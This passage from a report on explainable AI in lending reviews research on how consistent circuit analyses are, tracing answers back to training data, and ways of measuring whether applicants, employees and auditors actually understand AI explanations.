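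| What the comparison covered | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Layers and number of components | 73.2 percent |
| The same, with one agreed measure of success | 59.4 percent |
| Layers only | 57.3 percent |
| Layers only, among circuits of equal size | 27.1 percent |

The 27.1 percent figure is probably the fairest measure of outright disagreement about where the behaviour takes place. It is much lower than the headline figure but still high for evidence in an official file, since few regulators would rely on either of two auditors who disagreed about the location of a fault more than a quarter of the time.

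The circuits don't seem to be different descriptions of the same mechanism. If they were, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Any two circuits agreed on about 60 percent of sentences, but chance would produce almost all of this agreement given how often each circuit was right.

However, the analyses did find real structure, since their circuits led to different statements 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 42.3 percent for circuits of the same size made of randomly chosen connections.

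Mahale proposes that anyone who files such a statement should list the analytic choices a competent analyst could defend, run them all, and report how many support the statement. At the most lenient threshold in the study, 80 percent of the analyses would have to support it, and the most common statement had 41.1 percent. The rule is sensible because a regulator could apply it without deciding which choice is correct. But agreement wouldn't prove that the statement is true, since, as Mahale points out elsewhere, stable evidence can still track the wrong thing.

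The study covered one small model and one task, and Mahale has planned but not yet run a test on a second model. The study also didn't test attribution graphs. Building them involves similar choices, such as how many features to train and how many to remove, so it would be worth checking whether conclusions drawn from them also hold under different choices.

### Looking for the source in the training data

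An investigator may also want to know where a model learned something. Suppose the agent's reasoning text contains the claim that self-employed people often hide debts, although nothing in the applicant's file supports it. The lender might suspect that the model learned this claim from its training data.

Hohensinner and colleagues explain that a decision is difficult to trace to the training texts because training changes the model's parameters without recording which texts changed them. One public collection of web text, FineWeb, contains up to 15 trillion tokens. Researchers can investigate the connection between particular texts and parameters only if the developer discloses both, and the makers of the leading commercial models keep their data secret.

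The ideal test would be to remove a passage from the training data, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every passage is impossible, so researchers use influence estimates, which approximate the effect of giving one passage slightly more weight in training. For a passage z and an answer score f, such as the logarithm of the answer's probability, the estimate is

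influence of z on f ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its error on the passage. The first term measures how the answer's score changes with small changes in the parameters, and the last term measures the same for the error on the passage. H measures how sharply the total training error curves, which determines how far the parameters would move. A large positive result means that more weight on the passage would have made the answer more likely.

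Koh and Liang brought influence functions into modern machine learning in 2017. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic extended them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that influence was usually spread over many training passages. In larger models, the influential passages were often related to the answer in subject or ideas rather than wording.

The estimates are approximate, and Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that for neural networks they can differ considerably from the effect of actually retraining the model. The estimates also consider each passage separately. If a thousand web pages claim that self-employed people hide debts, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each page may appear harmless, like the unpaid bills in the Bayreuth case.

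Text matching is much faster. In 2025, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool finds parts of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longer and more distinctive ones, and shows the documents that contain them. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds.

A matching passage shows that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the answer. The phrase "insufficient income for the amount requested" probably appears in thousands of documents, and the model might have produced it without any particular one of them. It might also have copied the phrase from the lender's instructions. The OLMoTrace paper warns users not to treat the documents the tool retrieves as causes of the answer.

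A search for exact matches can also miss the source of a claim. The model may have learned the claim about self-employed people from pages that used different words, so finding no match doesn't rule out the training data as the source.

Sometimes an investigator can't trace a decision to its original source even with full access to the training data. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. As Hohensinner and colleagues point out, this can pass biases from one model to the next, and it adds another layer of unknown sources. An investigator might find the exact passage about self-employed people, learn that another company's model generated it, and have no way to find out what that model was trained on.

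## Measuring whether people understand a decision

Tracing a refusal back to a model's training data does not show whether the applicant understands the decision. To measure understanding, researchers either ask people how well they understand or give them a task that they would probably fail if they didn't. Tasks usually give stronger evidence, but they cost more, and a poorly designed task can be as misleading as a questionnaire.

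In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three settings for evaluating explanations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, summarise them roughly as follows:

- In application-grounded evaluation, people with the relevant expertise do the real task. The lender's own employees might check loan files with and without explanations.
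- In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. Paid volunteers might predict which of 20 invented applicants will get a loan.
- In functionally grounded evaluation, software calculates a score and no people take part. The deletion test for faithfulness belongs here.

Most machine learning researchers use functionally grounded evaluation, partly because studies with people take time and money. They assume that explanations with better scores help people more.

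### Asking people how well they understand

On a self-report scale, people rate how far they agree with a set of statements. Robert Hoffman and colleagues published the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in 2018. Its statements cover, among other things, whether the person understands how the system works and whether the explanation is detailed and complete enough. Researchers use the scale widely, but Baer and colleagues note that nobody has validated it psychometrically, that is, checked statistically that its statements measure what they are supposed to.

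Andreas Holzinger and colleagues introduced the System Causability Scale in 2020. People rate ten statements from 1 to 5, and the researcher adds up the ratings and divides by 50, so scores range from 0.2 to 1. The statements include that the person needed no support to understand the explanations and that the explanations arrived in good time. A lender could therefore raise its score by sending the same letters sooner.

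Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) validated their scale more carefully in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*. It measures how understandable a model's inputs (also called features) are, so a lender can use it before building the model. After interviews, focus groups and a pilot study, they had 1,440 people each rate three of nine inputs, such as debt, credit score and total cholesterol, against a list of statements. They used half of the participants to find out which statements belonged together and the other half to check the result. The final version has eight statements for numerical inputs and nine for categorical ones.

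One group of statements is about what an input means, such as "I know what this feature measures." The other is about whether the system should use the input, such as "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome." Someone who understands that a lender uses postcodes but objects to it would get a low score on the second group. Rossberg and colleagues rejected a focus group's idea about rating fairness because they considered it unrelated to understanding, so it is odd that they kept a statement about fairness. They also drafted statements about knowing how a change in an input would change the outcome. None of these made the final version, although this is probably what a refused applicant most needs to know.

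All three scales measure perceived understanding, or how well people say they understand, which can rise without any improvement in what they can do. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people saw charts explaining an AI's decisions, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised perceived understanding and trust, and about 94 percent of the rise in trust was associated with the rise in perceived understanding. But the participants only rated their own understanding, so text that merely sounded clear could have produced the same result.

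Perceived understanding can also fall when people learn more. In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues gave SHAP explanations of individual predictions to people without technical training, 40 in a supervised study and 107 online. Participants thought they understood how the model worked in general, but rated their understanding lower after the researchers examined it. Rozenblit and Keil had found the same overconfidence with everyday objects.

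A low rating is therefore hard to interpret. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an online loan-approval experiment in which people reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on the inputs. The experiment had 288 participants, according to *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a page from the researchers' laboratory, CG3HCI. The counterfactuals may have been confusing, or they may have made people notice what they didn't know. A lender that used these ratings alone to choose explanations for its letters might drop counterfactuals, which tell applicants what would change the result.

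### Comprehension questions

Studies can measure understanding by asking participants whether they understood or by asking comprehension questions, which have right answers. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists examples of both. In some medical studies participants only reported that they understood, while in another they had to name the three factors that most influenced a cancer diagnosis. Naming the factors is harder to fake, but people may be able to do it by reading the three longest bars off a chart, without knowing what the bars mean.

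In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) made this kind of test harder by adding questions the explanation couldn't answer. They trained a model on real credit data and told participants that it scored requests for a higher credit card limit. Some participants saw a chart of how much each factor had raised or lowered one applicant's score. Others saw a curve of how the score would change if one factor varied and everything else stayed the same. Every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation".

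| Question about one applicant | From the chart | From the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Which two factors had the biggest impact on the score? | Can answer | Cannot tell |
| Did this factor raise or lower the score? | Can answer | Cannot tell |
| Would a higher value of this factor raise or lower the score? | Cannot tell | Can answer |
| Which single change would bring the score to 50? | Cannot tell | Can answer |
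| Does the same hold for all applicants? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

In interviews with nine people, Xuan and colleagues found that participants mostly read explanations correctly when the explanations contained the answer. When the answer was missing, participants often invented one without noticing, for example by taking the shape of a curve as evidence of how important a factor was. Giving them more explanations didn't reliably help, because nobody had told them why their first reading was wrong.

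The researchers then built a chatbot that tells people when an explanation can't answer their question and shows them one that can. They tested it online with 316 people. Those who had used the chatbot were significantly better at recognising unanswerable questions, even without access to it during the test. However, they had spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for people who saw only an explanation, and had practised by asking at least ten questions. Some may simply have learned that "cannot tell" is often the right answer.

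"Cannot tell" is the right answer to six of the ten questions, so a participant who always chose it would score 60 percent without looking at the explanation. Xuan and colleagues therefore calculated separate scores for the questions people could answer and those they couldn't. That participant would score zero on the first set and 100 percent on the second.

### Predicting the system's output

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of simulatability test. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see one decision and predict what the output would be if the input were different.

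Suppose a lender's system approves 14 of 20 new applications, and a tester asks people to predict all 20 decisions. Anyone who always answers "approve" scores 70 percent, so the tester should measure how much of the remaining gap a person has closed:

share of the gap closed = (score − 70) ÷ (100 − 70)

| Correct predictions | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70 percent | None |
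| 15 of 20 | 75 percent | One sixth |
| 17 of 20 | 85 percent | Half |
| 20 of 20 | 100 percent | All |

A score of 75 percent means getting 15 of the 20 applications right, only one more than by always giving the same answer. If the system had approved ten of the 20, always answering "approve" would score 50 percent, and a score of 75 percent would be halfway between that and a perfect score.

Twenty applications are also too few to judge one person. Someone who predicts 70 percent of the lender's decisions in the long run would get 15 or more right on about two tests in five, and 17 or more on about one in nine. The tester therefore needs more applications or, to compare two explanations, many people.

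The total score can also hide real knowledge. Suppose a broker correctly predicts five of the six refusals but only nine of the 14 approvals. The broker identifies most of the refusals and someone who always answers "approve" identifies none, but both score 70 percent. It is better to report accuracy for refusals and approvals separately.

The tester must also compare the predictions with the system's decisions, even when those decisions are wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) does this in a test on identifying birds. A participant who names the right bird gets no credit for prediction if the model named another one. Likewise, someone who answers "approve" because the applicant seems likely to repay is judging the applicant, which may have nothing to do with how the lender's system decides.

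### Better explanations and better predictions

Baer and colleagues used a prediction test to find out how correct an explanation has to be before it helps. They needed a task that people couldn't solve by common sense, so they showed 200 people jagged curves and asked them to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Colouring marked the stretch the AI had supposedly used. Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's choice after each, then predicted 20 more without feedback.

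The researchers varied how much of the marked stretch was correct. The curves were split evenly between two classes, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average score | Share of the gap closed | People who could describe the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 69.0 percent | 38 percent | 14 of 51 |
| 85 percent | 62.5 percent | 25 percent | 17 of 51 |
| 70 percent | 54.4 percent | 9 percent | 4 of 50 |
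| 55 percent | 52.5 percent | 5 percent | 2 of 48 |

Scores were clearly lower at 70 percent overlap than at 100, but a further drop to 55 made little difference. The comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. A lender that raises the faithfulness score of its explanations by a few points therefore can't assume that applicants will understand more.

Even fully correct explanations didn't help everyone. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while others scored close to chance, so few people were near the average of 69 percent. Only 12 of the 23 could describe the pattern. The other 11 may have learned to use the colouring without forming a correct idea of the rule, or may have found the pattern hard to put into words.

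Perceived understanding fell much less than tested understanding as explanations got worse. Among people given fully correct explanations, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among those given the worst explanations, 37 percent still agreed, although nobody in that group scored above 75 percent. People's ratings of their own understanding correlated with their scores only when the explanations were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately (0.28 to 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match). Ratings are therefore least informative when an explanation is poor, which is when a lender most needs a warning.

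The experiment can't show how much a correct explanation helps compared with none, because every participant received some explanation, and few real decisions look like a jagged curve. But an earlier experiment found a similar gap between ratings and results. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had about 30 trained undergraduates make more than 2,000 predictions about models for text and for tables of data. Only two of the five explanation methods clearly helped, each in one kind of test, and the students' ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether it helped them. However, participants in *Transferable XAI* (2026) estimated an AI's outputs more accurately if they had received explanations.

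### Predicting the effect of a change

Counterfactual simulation is closer to what an applicant needs. Someone who can predict most of a lender's decisions may have noticed only that people with high incomes get loans. To answer "Would this person have got the loan with a normal income?", they need to know what mattered in this case. The test must include changes that make no difference, because otherwise anyone who always answers that the decision would change will score 100 percent.

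Hong and Roth (2026) used this method in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* to test explanations written by GPT-4, a 2023 language model. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with the model's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a slightly different question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. The volunteers predicted first without the model's explanation and then with it.

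| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4 percent | 63.4 percent |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model's behaviour. However, accuracy rose by only two percentage points, while confidence rose far more. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from practice, since people made predictions without explanations before making them with explanations. On questions that changed an assumption behind the original question, accuracy rose from 36 to 40 percent, which is still below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

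The volunteers' comments suggest that they predicted the model's answers well when the explanation contained a rule they could apply to the new question, and badly when they relied on a convincing detail that didn't affect the model's answer. In one case, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and because of this comparison a volunteer changed a correct prediction about police officers to a wrong one.

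### Spotting errors

An employee who confirms refusals needs to notice when the system is wrong. Being able to predict the system doesn't guarantee this, as Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in experiments published in 2021. About 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The researchers varied whether the model used two or eight inputs and whether people could see its formula.

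People who saw the formula of the two-input model were best at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's formula were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, for example about a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers thought the extra information had probably overloaded them. A lender that tested only how well people predicted the model's output would have concluded that showing the formula helped.

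A test of error-spotting should also count errors caught and false alarms separately. Suppose a tester gives two of a lender's employees 20 refusals to review, four of which are faulty. The first employee confirms all 20. The second overrules three of the faulty refusals but also three sound ones. Both are right about 16 of the 20, or 80 percent, although the first caught no errors and the second caught three of the four. With separate counts, the lender can decide how many false alarms it will accept for each error caught.

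The largest body of evidence concerns how well people do a task overall. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options. The effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's results vary.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
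| AI advice with explanations against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 |
| AI advice with explanations against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. An effect of 0.09 means that the average person with an explanation does better than roughly 54 percent of people who have only the advice. If explanations had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. Even 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated the experiments for weaknesses in design and reporting that could bias their results. The effect was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is too small to distinguish from zero. No type of explanation did significantly better than another.

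Explanations may still improve understanding despite the small effects in these figures. If the AI is usually right, people can do well by following it blindly, and those who understand it may do no better. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests another reason for the small effects. It reanalyses two experiments and finds that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts. They did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they added hardly any information that people didn't already have. Similarly, an employee who can already see the applicant's recorded income gains little from a chart that repeats it. If the system has misread 4,100 euros as 1,400, showing the recorded figure next to the bank statement would help much more.

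### Contesting a decision

The strongest evidence that an applicant understands a wrongful refusal well enough is that she contests it on the right ground and wins. To do this, she has to notice the error, see that it matters and explain it to someone who can correct it. The experiments in Haag's meta-analysis don't test this, because participants only chose between fixed options.

A lender could test a new version of its letter against the old one by sending each to half of its refused applicants at random. An auditor would have to check a sample of refusals from each group, including uncontested ones, because the number of successful complaints wouldn't show how many refusals had been wrong. Suppose the auditor finds 40 wrongful refusals in each sample, and the applicants had successfully contested six with the old letter and 18 with the new one. The success rate is then 15 percent with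 the old letter and 45 percent with the new one. The auditor should also check how many people wasted time contesting sound refusals.

An applicant's success in challenging a decision depends on more than understanding it. She may understand the error but have no time to complain, or her complaint may go to an employee who rejects them all. Another applicant may succeed without understanding anything because the lender reviews every complaint from the beginning. Random assignment makes the comparison between the letters fair, but a low success rate with both could still result from the complaints process. The auditor can distinguish poor understanding from a problem with that process by reading the complaints and counting how many name the real error, whatever the lender decided.

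### Substitutes for the people and the task

Researchers often recruit participants through websites that pay people to do small tasks. All 200 of Baer and colleagues' participants had at least a bachelor's degree, which isn't true of all loan applicants. In Xuan and colleagues' online study, 81 percent of participants had less than moderate familiarity with applying for a credit limit. Participants may read more carefully than real applicants because the researchers check their attention, or less carefully because the decision doesn't affect them.

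Paid volunteers who read about an invented applicant can't check her data against their own knowledge. A real applicant knows what she earns, so she can see straight away that a recorded income of 1,400 euros is wrong. A volunteer can see this only if the researcher also supplies the correct income, and the test then measures whether the volunteer notices that two numbers don't match. An explanation that just shows the applicant her data may therefore be more useful in practice than it looks in an online study.

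Testing whether people can predict an AI's answer may not show how well they make decisions with its help. In 2020 Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for an AI that judged the fat content of meals from photographs. In one experiment, people predicted the AI's answer, and in another they judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help. The results of the first experiment didn't predict those of the second. People's trust and preferences didn't predict how well they judged the fat content either.

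Some explanations reveal the decision that people are being asked to predict. Someone who reads "Her income was too low for this loan" can predict a refusal without understanding anything about the system. Hase and Bansal avoided this in their forward tests by explaining the practice cases but not the test cases. Baer and colleagues showed explanations throughout, but the colouring marked only where to look, not whether there was a peak or a valley.

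Testing people is slow and expensive, so some researchers use models in their place. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), one model learns to predict another's outputs with the help of explanations, and its accuracy serves as an estimate of how useful the explanations would be to people. This is a functionally grounded test, since no person takes part.

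Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that a language model asked to predict another model's decisions may hardly use the explanations it is given. The task was to predict how the other model would classify texts, for instance by the profession of the person described. Given only the names of the classes, without examples or explanations, the language models already scored above 70 percent on several datasets, probably because they were classifying the texts themselves. For the class "dentist", one method's explanation listed words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another's listed "Professor" and "Scholarship", which suggest a different profession. Yet both methods had the same average score, 71.2 percent, on the set of texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons.

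Researchers can try to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0". But Poché and colleagues found that this rewards explanations that leak the answer. A worthless explanation they made up, which revealed only which name belonged to which label, beat every real method. They recommend including such an explanation as a warning in every test of this kind, using several language models, and choosing more cases where the model being explained is wrong.

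Hong and Roth's results are another reason for caution about using language models in place of people. Explanations improved people's predictions by about two percentage points, but improved those of the stronger language model by about 15 and the weaker one by about 30. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the language models could apparently decline to guess. But on the questions that people also answered, the language model agreed with them only about 60 percent of the time, when random guessing between two answers would produce agreement half the time. A lender could use a language model to find letters that are obviously confusing, but shouldn't report the result as evidence that applicants understand.

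### Choosing a measure for each stakeholder

The table below matches these measures to what each stakeholder needs. It also gives a comparison for each score, because people can do well on most of these tests without understanding much.

| Stakeholder's need | Suitable measure | Compare the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant: decide whether to complain | Contesting faulty refusals and accepting sound ones | Applicants who received a different letter |
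| Applicant: decide what to change before reapplying | Predicting the effect of a change | Always answering that the change would help |
| Employee: overrule faulty refusals | Spotting errors at normal working speed | Employees who see the score without an explanation |
| Auditor: forecast how the system will treat new applicants | Predicting outputs, with approvals and refusals counted separately | Always giving the more common answer |
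| Investigator: establish what caused one refusal | Comprehension questions, including some that the evidence can't answer | Always answering "cannot tell" |
| Developer: choose inputs that applicants will recognise | The statements about meaning in the Feature Understandability Scale, then a question about what the input means | Other inputs the model could use |
| Approving manager: decide whether the system is good enough | Spotting flaws planted in the safety argument | False alarms about sound parts of the argument |

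Self-reports are still useful alongside a test. If applicants rate their confidence after each answer, the lender can check whether they are more confident when they are right. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, people's average confidence on a four-point scale was 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for wrong ones. An applicant who is confident and wrong is worse off than one who knows she doesn't understand, because the confident applicant is less likely to ask for help.

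If a lender can run only one test with applicants, it should probably test whether they can predict the effect of a change. The lender can find the correct answers by rerunning its model, and applicants need this ability to plan and to judge whether an error is worth a complaint. The lender should recruit people who have recently applied for a loan, including some who read poorly. It should also put a wrong income in a few of the files, because an applicant who earns 4,100 euros might correctly predict the effect of that income without noticing that the lender recorded it as 1,400.
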